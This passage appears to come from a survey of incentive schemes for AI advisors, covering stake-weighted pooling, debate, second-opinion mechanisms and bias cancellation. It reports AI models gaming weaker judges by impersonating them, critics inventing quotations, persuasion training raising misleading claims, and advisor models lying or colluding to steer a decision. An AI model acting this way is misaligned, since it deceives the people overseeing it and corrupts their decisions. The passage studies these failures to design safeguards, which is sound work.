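| 12 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.121 | 40.8 | 7.9 | 24.0 |

WALLA I was much better than a plain average throughout, but it fell further behind the centralized method as the number of copies grew. On BayesX, its error was 2 points larger than the centralized method's with four copies and 16 points larger with twelve. The informed copy always had the highest stake, so the gap probably grew because the others' small stakes added up. If eleven uninformed copies each stake a tenth as much as the informed one, together they have more than half the weight. WALLA II did better than WALLA I on PubMedQA with twelve copies, with a gap of 0.085, but about as badly on BayesX.

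Other tests used all four models, which have different strengths. MedMCQA consists of questions from medical entrance exams, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions. For ARC-Challenge, the researchers used networks trained on MMLU. In the PubMedQA test, one model received a relevant abstract and another received an irrelevant one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

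| Test | Best single model | Plain average | Centralized | WALLA I | WALLA I, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 79.8 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| MMLU | 87.2 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.4 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| PubMedQA, two abstracts | – | 74.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 87.2 |

On MedMCQA, WALLA I beat every individual model. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, it came close to Gemma 2, the best of the four, although no one had specified which model was best.

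For the last column, Luo and colleagues first calibrated each model by training a correction that brought its stated confidence closer to its accuracy. Calibration helped a lot on PubMedQA and hurt slightly on ARC-Challenge. It also made the pooled forecast less well calibrated. On MedMCQA, the average gap between the pooled forecast's confidence and its accuracy rose from 7.6 to 10.6 percentage points. This may be because averaging well-calibrated forecasts tends to produce one that is too cautious.

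When the researchers calibrated only Gemma 2, its average payout on MedMCQA rose from −0.0093 to −0.0045. They conclude that the scheme gives firms a reason to calibrate their models. On MMLU, Gemma's payout rose from −0.0052 to −0.0028, but the uncertainty was much larger than the difference.

These experiments trained only the stakes. The payouts never changed a model's forecasts, so the experiments don't test whether a model trained on these payouts would stay honest. The theory implies that honesty would earn the model the most, but it doesn't show that training would lead the model to report honestly.

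The training also taught the network to stake more than the amount that earns the most. After each question, the network learned from the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model did worse than the baseline. Suppose a model beats the baseline by 0.3 half the time and loses by 0.3 otherwise, and can't predict which will happen. Its average advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But with *c* at 0.5, the best stakes in hindsight are 0.3 and 0, and the network learns to stake their average, 0.15. Luo and colleagues note that their training method encourages models to keep participating. A firm that cared only about payouts might have withdrawn on MMLU, where all four models lost on average, though the range of uncertainty included zero for Gemma and Llama.

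### Equal advisors, and forecasts that guide a decision

Luo and colleagues don't test what happens if the advisors are equally good, or if the pooled forecast determines an action. The analysis below is based on their payout formula.

If all the advisors are equally good and know it, none has an edge, so they all stake zero. The company then has no weights for pooling their forecasts. Both baselines are also undefined, because they divide by the total stake of the other advisors. The experiments avoid this because the networks never produce a stake of exactly zero. A company could use a plain average when this happens, or give every advisor a small fixed weight.

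The problem is that an advisor's stake depends on whether it forecasts better than the others, not on how much it would improve the pooled forecast. Suppose two models' forecasts differ from the true probability by independent errors with mean squares of 0.04 and 0.05. The best weighted average has a mean squared error of about 0.022. But the second model's expected score is 0.01 worse than the first's, so it should stake nothing, and the company loses the benefit of averaging.

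The other case brings back the incentive to influence the decision. Suppose each model reports a forecast and a stake for each of two drugs. The company tests the drug with the higher pooled forecast and pays out only on that drug. One model correctly puts the chances of success at 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Its rival forecasts 0.6 and 0.5, with a stake of 0.05 on each. The accurate model's edge is the square of its rival's error, which is 0.01 on A and 0.09 on B. Its highest expected payout depends on the square of its edge, so with *c* at 0.5 it is 0.00005 if the company tests A and 0.00405 if it tests B. The payout on B is 81 times as large because the model's edge and its stake are both nine times as large. Under the zero-sum score, the payout on B would be only nine times as large.

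If the informed model is honest and chooses its best stakes, the pooled forecasts are about 0.62 for A and 0.31 for B, and the company tests A. If the model instead reports 0 for A with a stake of 0.2, the pooled forecast for A falls to 0.12, so the company tests B and the chance of success drops from 0.7 to 0.2. The model loses nothing by lying, because the company never settles the bets on A. A plain average would limit how far one model could pull down the forecast for A, but here the model can get as much weight as it needs by staking more.

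If the models had the same information, neither would have an edge on either drug, so neither would gain by influencing which one the company tested. But their stakes would then be useless as weights. The differences in knowledge that make WALLA worth using also give an advisor a reason to influence the decision.

The company could remove this incentive by combining WALLA with a lottery over the drugs and dividing each payout by the probability that the lottery picks the drug tested. The model would then lose 0.116 on average by lying about A, but the company would have to accept the usual drawbacks of a lottery.

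## Paying advisors for changing the decision

The schemes so far try to ensure that an advisor gains nothing by changing the principal's decision. A principal can instead pay advisors for changing it. If anyone who can overturn the current decision earns money by doing so, a decision that nobody overturns should be hard to improve on.

### Paying for each change of mind

Grace (2014), in *how to buy a truth from a liar*, imagines a principal with a yes-or-no question and an advisor who has plenty of evidence but may be dishonest. The principal can check that each piece of evidence is real but not that the advisor has shown all of it, and the advisor could support either answer by carefully choosing what to show. Grace proposes paying the advisor every time the principal changes its mind within a fixed period.

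Suppose the drug company is leaning towards drug B, and a model has three documents about drug A. The first reports that A works well in mice, the second that it damaged the liver in a later study, and the third that a contaminated batch caused the damage. If the model shows them in this order, the company switches to A, back to B, and then to A again, and pays three times. If the model stopped after the second document, it would miss the third payment. In general, if the company's current choice differs from the one it would make with all the evidence, the model can earn at least one more payment by showing the rest of it.

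The company doesn't have to put a value on any outcome, and the advisor doesn't have to share the company's values. But the company also pays for needless reversals. If the company had favored A from the start, the advisor could have shown it the liver study and then the explanation, and been paid for both changes even though the company ended up favoring A again.

The company could also cheat by reading the evidence, privately changing its mind and refusing to say so. Grace suggests that the company commit to acting on its official view when the period ends, or to betting on that view, so that pretending to hold a false view would hurt the company.

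### Debate as a payment scheme

With two advisors, each can earn by correcting the other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect any further statement to change the judge's mind.

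Debate can also settle questions that the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, two more than the true figure. She must also say how many are below half a million. Her count must be wrong for the lower half of the range, the upper half or both, and Bob picks a half where it is wrong. She splits that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. By checking a single advisor's answer, the judge can settle only problems in NP, a class that PSPACE contains.

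All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes formal protocols in which the side arguing for the correct answer always expects the larger payoff, even with limited computing power. This isn't guaranteed outside such protocols. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

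Suppose a sound objection to a wrong decision succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a misleading objection to a right decision succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If an advisor gains 1 point for a successful objection and loses 1 point for a failed one, a sound objection gains 0.2 points on average and a misleading one loses 0.6. With the same reward, any penalty between 0.25 and 1.5 points would let only sound objections gain points on average. But if misleading objections succeeded as often as sound ones, any penalty large enough to deter them would deter the sound ones too.

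### Asking for a second opinion

Hudson and colleagues pay advisors for changing the decision in order to find out which outcomes a forecast should mention. The table gives the full figures for their example of the old and new software systems.

| Outcome | Value to the principal | Chance with the old system | Chance with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
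| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

When all four outcomes are reported separately, the old system has an expected value of 7.6 and the new one 7.45, so the principal keeps the old one. If a report groups some outcomes together, the principal treats those in each group as equally likely. A report that gives only "works" and "fails" makes the old system look worth 7.4 and the new one 7.75, so the principal installs the new one. Separating minor failures from major ones changes the values to 7.9 and about 7.4, so the principal correctly keeps the old system. The principal doesn't need to know whether the system would exceed its target or just meet it.

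As an earlier section explained, no score can in general get a single advisor to choose the right level of detail. If the new system had a 75 per cent chance of exceeding its target and no chance of merely meeting it, it would be the better choice, with an expected value of 7.75. But a report that listed only "works", "minor failure" and "major failure" would look the same as before. The principal would keep the old system and see no sign that the report had left out an important distinction.

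Hudson and colleagues therefore add a second advisor. In their *second opinion mechanism*, the first advisor proposes a set of outcomes, and the second either repeats it or splits some of the outcomes further. Let S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the two reports on a scale from 0 to 1. The first advisor receives

2S₁ − S₂,

minus 4 if the second report would lead the principal to a different decision. The second advisor receives the negative of this amount. Simplicity can never earn the first advisor more than 2 points, so it can't make up for a changed decision.

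The table shows the rewards in the software example if simplicity is 1 minus a quarter of the number of outcomes. When a report makes no distinctions, the two systems look equally good, so the principal keeps the old one by default.

| First advisor's report | Decision | Second advisor's best reply | New decision | First advisor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distinctions | Old | Works, fails | New | −3 |
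| Works, fails | New | Works, minor failure, major failure | Old | −3.25 |
| Works, minor failure, major failure | Old | The same report | Old | 0.25 |
| All four outcomes | Old | The same report | Old | 0 |

The first advisor does best by including three outcomes in its report. The second repeats that report, because adding detail without changing the decision would only lower its reward. In equilibrium nobody changes the decision, since the first advisor has already included anything the second could use to change it.

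The rewards depend on which decision each report would lead to, not on how the chosen system performs, so the principal doesn't have to test the option it rejects. But it needs an honest, detailed forecast to calculate the probabilities for each report from. For cases where it has none, Hudson and colleagues have the advisors make forecasts too, and add a zero-sum score large enough to outweigh any gain from changing the decision with a false forecast.

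The second opinion mechanism penalizes a report that makes no distinctions, even though it leads to the right decision in this example. The *rebuttal mechanism* gives the first advisor a chance to reply by splitting the outcomes once more. If S₃ is the simplicity of this last report, the first advisor receives

4S₁ − 2S₂ + S₃,

minus 8 if the final decision differs from the one its first report led to. It gains 4 if the second advisor changed the decision and it changed the decision back. The second advisor again receives the negative.

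The first advisor earns 2.25 if it makes no distinctions between outcomes and nobody objects. If the second advisor splits the outcomes into "works" and "fails", the first can separate minor failures from major ones, restore the old decision and earn 6.25, so the second advisor does better by not objecting. The principal then makes the right decision but learns nothing about the risk of a major failure. The second opinion mechanism is therefore better for a principal that wants to understand its choice.

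### Experiments with masks and unit tests

Hudson and colleagues first trained a model to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to show to a judge, a neural network trained on partly hidden images. The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of images with 784 pixels each. The same model played every turn. On each turn it received the previous selection and could repeat it, add pixels or start again. Its reward was higher when it showed fewer pixels. It also received a bonus if its additions changed the judge's answer substantially, and a penalty if the next turn's additions did.

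The model first learned to show more pixels and then to leave out unnecessary ones. After 400 training steps it showed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge identified 98.6 per cent of the digits. When one selection of pixels had to serve for two digits, the model needed 54.3 pixels on average for the judge to identify each digit with the same accuracy.

These selections usually led to the right answer, but many didn't meet the mechanism's main goal, which is that adding any more pixels shouldn't change the judge's answer much. The researchers added up to 32 pixels to each selection, choosing those that changed the answer the most. Only 41 per cent of the single-digit selections kept the judge's answer close both to what it was before the addition and to its answer for the full image. A harsher penalty and a stricter definition of a changed answer raised this to 91 per cent, but the average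 selection grew from 31 to 72 pixels.

Every added pixel was genuine, so real evidence can mislead a judge too. The judge's quality made a large difference. In tests on smaller images, a search overturned 22 per cent of the final selections when the judge had been trained to resist misleading pixels, and 66 per cent when it hadn't.

The second set of experiments was closer to a real use. A model saw two solutions to a programming problem and proposed *unit tests*, short checks that a program gives the right answer for a particular input. A judge used the results to decide which solution was better. When asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 on average. Asking insistently for brevity reduced this to just under 2, but the tests were less useful to the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which couldn't see the code. Prompts describing either mechanism gave better results with fewer tests than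 the ordinary prompts. With one version, the judge chose correctly 86 per cent of the time using 2.5 tests on average. The results show that the model understood the incentives, but they don't show that the payments work, because the researchers ran only the first turn and paid no rewards.

They then trained eight open models with actual rewards, using a copy of each model as its judge. The table shows the average number of tests proposed and how often the judge chose correctly when one solution was clearly better.

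| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
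| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Six of the eight models ended up proposing fewer tests, and only Nemotron 3 Nano lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But accuracy fell in seven models, and the average change across all eight was a drop of 3.8 points, so the shorter sets of tests probably left out some useful information. The smallest model seems to have been too weak to learn the game, and the largest had little to gain from training.

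### Competing for approval

In these experiments, a model could influence the judge only by choosing which pixels to show or which tests to run. If advisors can write whatever they like, paying them for influence may simply reward persuasion.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models with about 8 billion parameters each to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A third model played 20 different people, who each read two competing messages and chose one. Training made each model more likely to write messages like the ones the majority preferred. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

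Another AI model checked the messages for misleading or invented claims. The win rates are against the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
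| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The rate of misleading messages rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6 per cent, is about three more misleading posts per hundred. In one example, a model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The persuasion also worked on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons.

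Two messages competed every time, but neither model could point out the other's errors, and the audience never saw the original description, biography or article. A model could therefore invent a detail to win approval at no risk.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without an opponent. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also learned to argue against the solution as a critic, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers did not train the judge, and they used the true answers only to measure the results.

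Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. With a critic, accuracy held up after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 per cent with one and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

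Kenton and colleagues also tested competition without criticism, in which the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred. This arrangement, which closely resembles El and Zou's, led the model to exploit the judge even faster than when it was judged alone.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote at such length that it won almost every debate, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. Even with a limit, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the replies became more aggressive.

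In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this result was less encouraging partly because the problems were too easy for the models.

A judge may not believe an advisor that tells the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic on the true answers, rewarding it for leading the judge to the right verdict whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

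Earlier work on a reading test also found that having an opponent matters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a single advisor to persuade the judge made no difference. But the judge did almost as well when it read two advisors who couldn't see each other's arguments, so most of the benefit may have come from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

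### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. None of the models were trained for the study. A stronger model answered programming or logic problems and defended its answers. In one of the two conditions compared, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged each answer right or wrong.

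The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by between 7 and 16 points. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss model, it worked through the problem itself in 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed without a critic, but in only 31 per cent of those with one. Five pairs are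 too few to support a general rule, but the pattern fits the results of debate training, where critics bluffed most when the judge was least able to check them.

In the successful pairs, reading the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged at least 94 per cent of the time. However, these tests involved no rewards, and a chance to reply may matter more when the critic has learned to mislead.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before relying on a critic. The drug company could use past trials with known results to test whether the challenger judges drugs better than the company's staff do, and whether the staff check the challenger's objections or just repeat them. It could then pay only for objections based on something it can verify, such as a study it can read or an analysis it can rerun. An objection based only on a forecast is harder to reward safely, because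 the company never tests a drug it has dropped.

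## Advisors with preferences of their own, and advisors that cooperate

Some advisors, such as a model run by the maker of drug B, have their own stake in the decision. If the maker would gain $1 million from the drug company testing B, a payment of up to $100 for accuracy would hardly affect the model's advice. The drug company can try to cancel such a preference, outweigh it, or set it against the preferences of other advisors. But advisors that prefer the same decision can help each other bring it about.

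### Cancelling a known stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster how likely rain is before choosing a place for a ceremony. If rain is likely enough, she rents a banquet hall. Otherwise, she uses the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is 0.5 or more, the kickback is $5, and she pays the forecaster by the dollar version of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 expects $76 for reporting 0.4. Reporting 0.5 earns an expected $75 plus the kickback, or $80. Boutilier's *compensation rule* subtracts from the payment the forecaster's stake in whichever decision the mayor takes. She therefore pays $5 less if she rents the hall, so reporting 0.5 earns $75 in total, which is less than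 the $76 for an honest report.

Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule is a proper score minus the expert's stake in the decision. The mayor doesn't have to reveal in advance how she will decide, as long as she promises the deduction and the forecaster can check which place she chose.

The deduction removes only the outside stake. That is enough for the mayor, because she finds out whether it rained regardless of where she holds the ceremony. The drug company tests only one drug, so it would also need a lottery, a zero-sum score or some other scheme.

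Large stakes are also expensive to cancel. The company would have to charge the maker of B $1 million for testing B, and the maker would rather say nothing and hope the company tests B anyway. To make the maker willing to take part whatever it expects the company to do, the company might have to offer it as much as $1 million for a test of A. Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose stakes are small or whose interests are close to the principal's, or employees who can't refuse to take part.

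The principal must also know the stake. If it knows each stake only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the principal always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. Suppose the kickback is really $6 and the mayor deducts $5. The remaining dollar gives the forecaster a reason to lie only if the forecaster's belief is between 0.4 and 0.5. In those cases the mayor is nearly indifferent between the hall and the park, so she loses little by choosing wrong.

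### Private stakes

If the advisors' stakes are private, the principal can't cancel them exactly. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no mechanism with a finite budget can then always reach the decision the principal would take if it knew the advisors' true beliefs. The only exception is when that decision would be the same whatever the advisors believed.

A small enough lie costs the advisor less than it gains, as with forecasts that change their own outcome. For example, suppose a city spends $10 million times the forecast probability of a severe storm on flood barriers. It pays an expert by a Brier score that runs from $0 to $1,000, and the expert secretly gains $1 for every $100,000 the city spends. Exaggerating the probability by 0.05 costs the expert $2.50 on average and brings in $5. This is the most profitable lie, and it makes the city overspend by $500,000.

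Doubling the budget would halve both the lie and the overspending. More advisors can help too. If ten experts share the $1,000 and the city averages their forecasts, one biased expert still exaggerates by 0.05, but the city overspends by only $50,000. If all ten have the same stake, though, the overspending is $500,000 again. In cases like this one, Wüthrich and colleagues show that the error no mechanism can avoid is roughly

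(γ/β) · ℓ²/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here γ is the sum of the advisors' stakes, β the budget, *n* the number of advisors, and ℓ the amount by which the decision changes when the average forecast goes from 0 to 1.

Their *adaptive-payment mechanism* comes close to this limit for a family of decision rules made up of straight-line pieces. It spends more of the budget on accuracy where a small change in the reports would change the decision most. They also warn that spreading a fixed budget over more advisors gives each one less reason to research carefully.

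### Bribes

A stake that comes from a bribe is easier to deal with, because the briber will only pay if the bribe is worth the money. Wüthrich and colleagues model a construction company that might offer an expert a small share of whatever the city spends on barriers. They prove that if the city's budget for advice is large enough, the company does best by offering nothing, and the city reaches exactly the decision it wanted.

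The bribe is expensive because it applies to all the spending, including what the city would have spent anyway. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 0.5, so the city would spend $5 million, and the construction company makes 10 cents on each dollar. If the city budgets $2 million for a single expert, a bribe of 1 cent per $100 costs the company about $500 but raises spending by $2,500, which earns the company only $250. Bribery is unprofitable once the budget exceeds $1 million for one expert, or $100,000 for ten.

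Those are large sums for advice on a $5 million project. The result also depends on how the briber pays. If a construction company could estimate the honest level of spending, it could offer the expert a share of only the spending above that level, and some bribe of this kind would be profitable at any budget.

### Reports of preference, with a later verdict

In *Binary Decisions in DAOs*, Braz, Correia and Poças (2026) accept that experts' preferences will affect a decision, and they try to give the experts' beliefs more weight. A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, runs on rules written into software on a blockchain. In their scheme, a small council chooses between two options. Each expert reports a number, positive for A and negative for B, and the sign of the total determines the choice.

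An expert whose report changes the decision owes a tax equal to the others' net preference for the option that lost. An automatic evaluation later classifies the decision as a success or a failure. After a success, the organization refunds the tax and pays every expert a bonus. After a failure, it doubles the tax and charges every expert the amount of the bonus.

In the paper's example, three experts decide whether to adopt a new financial protocol (A) or reject it (B).

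| Expert | Personal gain | Believed chance that A succeeds | Believed chance that B succeeds | Report with a bonus of 8 | Report with a bonus of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 from A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 from B | 0.50 | 0.75 | −10 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 from A | 0.50 | 0.75 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | | | | −1 (B wins) | 1 (A wins) |

Braz and colleagues call an expert *aligned* if it personally prefers the option it considers more likely to succeed. Experts 1 and 2 are aligned, and the reports in the table are their best reports whatever the other experts do. Expert 3 prefers A but considers B more likely to succeed. It might sometimes gain by reporting a different number, but never by swinging the decision towards the option it considers less likely to succeed. Braz and colleagues call this property *safe deviation*. For instance, if expert 3 reported 5 to get A adopted, its expected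 payoff would fall from 3 to 1.

The bonus has to be large enough for beliefs to outweigh personal preferences. In the example, the preferences shift the total towards A by 3, and each unit of bonus shifts it towards B by 0.5, so the bonus must be more than 6 per expert. The organization can't work out the required bonus beforehand, because it knows neither the preferences nor the beliefs. The experts can also lose more than they can gain. If B is chosen and then fails, expert 2 has to pay 26.

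Even a very large bonus doesn't fully remove the influence of preferences. The scheme gives more weight to an expert that is confident in the option it prefers, so expert 3's opinion would count twice as much if it stood to gain from B. The guarantee of a correct decision assumes that these weights are the right ones and that the experts act independently, but Braz and colleagues note that a coalition could manipulate the taxes.

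### Using one agent to correct another

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines what a principal could do with the free and unlimited rewards of training if it doesn't know what its AI agents want or can do.

In their *peer reward* scheme, each agent reports its type, which covers its preferences, abilities and beliefs. The principal scores the report by how well that type's beliefs predict the other agents' reports. The principal then subtracts the reported type's value for the outcome, much as Boutilier's rule does, and sets an infinite penalty for departing from the plan. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this can make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any plan the agents are able to carry out. The result requires at least two agents, and each possible type of an agent must have different beliefs about the other agents.

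The rewards may have to be very large. The principal must multiply the score by at least the most an agent could gain from a lie, divided by the squared distance between the beliefs of the two types that are hardest to tell apart. Suppose one type thinks another agent has good news with probability 2/3 and a second type is certain of it. The squared distance is then 2/9, so to deter a lie that would gain an agent 1,000 points, the principal must multiply the score by at least 4,500. If the two probabilities differed by only 0.01, the multiplier would have to be at least 5 million.

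The principal also needs to know what every possible type of agent wants and believes, and Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. The result does not rule out other equilibria. In their example, two agents each have a high or a low signal. Under the same rewards, it is also an equilibrium for one agent always to report "high" and the other always to report "low", so the principal learns nothing.

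Their second scheme, *coupled rewards*, makes each agent's reward depend on what the other does. For example, two AI agents might each set the dose for half the patients in a trial. Both know the ideal dose, but one prefers a dose 1 unit above it and the other 1 unit below, so their biases are 1 and −1. If the company's loss is the sum of the squared errors and it leaves the agents alone, its loss is 1² + 1², or 2.

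The company doesn't know the biases, but suppose it knows that they are equal and opposite. In this case, the coupled rewards amount to a penalty for disagreement. Each agent loses

½ · (1/η − 1) · (difference between the doses)²,

where η is a positive number that the company chooses. With η at 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference. The first agent then sets its dose 0.1 above the ideal and the second 0.1 below, because going any further would cost each of them more in penalties than it gained. The company's loss falls to 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. For biases *b*₁ and *b*₂, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the loss is

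(η²/2) · (*b*₂ − *b*₁)²,

which the company can make as small as it likes by lowering η.

This works because the company knows how the two biases are related. In general, the two biases must lie on a known curve where a higher bias in one agent always means a lower bias in the other, and if one agent is unbiased, so is the other. The rewards depend on the curve. If the company wrongly assumes opposite biases and both agents want a dose 1 unit too high, they agree perfectly and incur no penalty, and the loss stays at 2. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not lie on any such curve, and leave open how to design the rewards in that case.

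### Competition among biased advisors

Opposing biases can help even without rewards. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI models, each backed by a different drug company. Each model's preferences favor good outcomes for the patient, but also prescriptions of its own company's drug. Since a prescription for one drug is a lost sale for the others, these biases cancel when the models' preferences are added together.

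The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' utility functions, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and state of the world. Collina and colleagues prove that if this holds, and each advisor alone could tell the user enough to choose the best action, then in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned advisor.

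Suppose ε is zero and the models leave the doctor poorly informed. Any of them could switch to telling her everything, and she would then make the same choices whichever model had switched. In equilibrium no model gains by switching, so each does at least as well with a poorly informed doctor as with a fully informed one. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high as it would be if she were fully informed. That average equals the doctor's utility apart from a constant, so she loses nothing either. For the same reason, the models in the average can't all gain by agreeing to mislead her.

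The condition fails if the models share a bias. For example, if the maker of another good drug has no model, all the existing models will be biased against that drug, and no weighting cancels that bias. The theorem also assumes that the models have the same information and that the doctor understands how each one behaves. If she instead tries all the models and then relies only on the one that serves her best, Collina and colleagues get a similar guarantee without assuming that a single model could give her all the information.

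They also tested how easy it is to find a good weighted average of the advisors. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt representing the user, and again under up to 100 rewordings representing imperfectly aligned advisors. The best mixture of advisors matched the user much better than any single advisor. The same happened with film ratings and with survey answers from real people. Rewordings of one prompt are a fairly easy test because their errors scatter around the user's judgments, while companies with a common commercial interest might all err in the same direction.

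### When the same lie suits everyone

A shared preference is also a problem for the zero-sum score, because Hudson's theorem assumes that advisors care only about their reward. Suppose drugs A and B have true chances of success of 0.5 and 0.25. If both models are honest, the company tests A and each model earns zero on average. If both report 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B, the company tests B and each model again earns zero. Since lying doesn't change their expected reward, both models are better off lying if they have even a slight preference for B.

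Under the optimistic rule, either model could break this pact by honestly reporting 0.5 for A, which would get A tested and win that model an expected 0.26² from the other, or $6.76 in the dollar version. In a one-off decision, the pact therefore holds only if a test of B is worth more than $6.76 to each model. The company could raise this figure to $6,760 by multiplying the score by a thousand. This would cost the company nothing, since the models pay each other, but a firm might then owe as much as $100,000 on a single trial.

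The models could instead agree to overstate B's chances, but that agreement is much weaker, because under the same rule a model that switches to an honest forecast for B gets both the money and the decision it prefers.

Repeated decisions make a pact easier to keep, because each model can threaten to go back to being honest if the other cheats. If there is a 99 per cent chance of another such decision after each one, the models can expect about 100 decisions in total. Understating A is then stable as long as a test of B is worth about 7 cents to each model. The company can weaken the threat by changing its panel between decisions.

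Copies of one model may not need threats to keep a pact. If two copies always answer the same question in the same way, neither can break the pact alone. Models that are only similar may have some of this advantage too. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research in which models from the same family were more likely to settle on the same choice when they couldn't communicate. Models from different firms are less likely to share a preference in the first place.

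Advisors that disagree can also collude just to earn more. Suppose two models estimate a drug's chance of success at 0.2 and 0.8, and the company pays each according to a separate Brier score. If both report honestly, they receive $132 in total whether or not the drug succeeds. If both report 0.5, they receive $150, and they can use a side payment to ensure that both gain. Under a zero-sum score with a third advisor, the same collusion moves $9 from the third advisor to the pair.

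Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, showed that a scheme can reward honesty and still make this kind of collusion impossible. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, a coalition's total reward in their scheme depends only on the average of its members' reports, and changing that average lowers the total under at least one outcome. This prevents a guaranteed profit, but advisors could still accept a lower reward to get the decision they want.

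### Collusion among language-model agents

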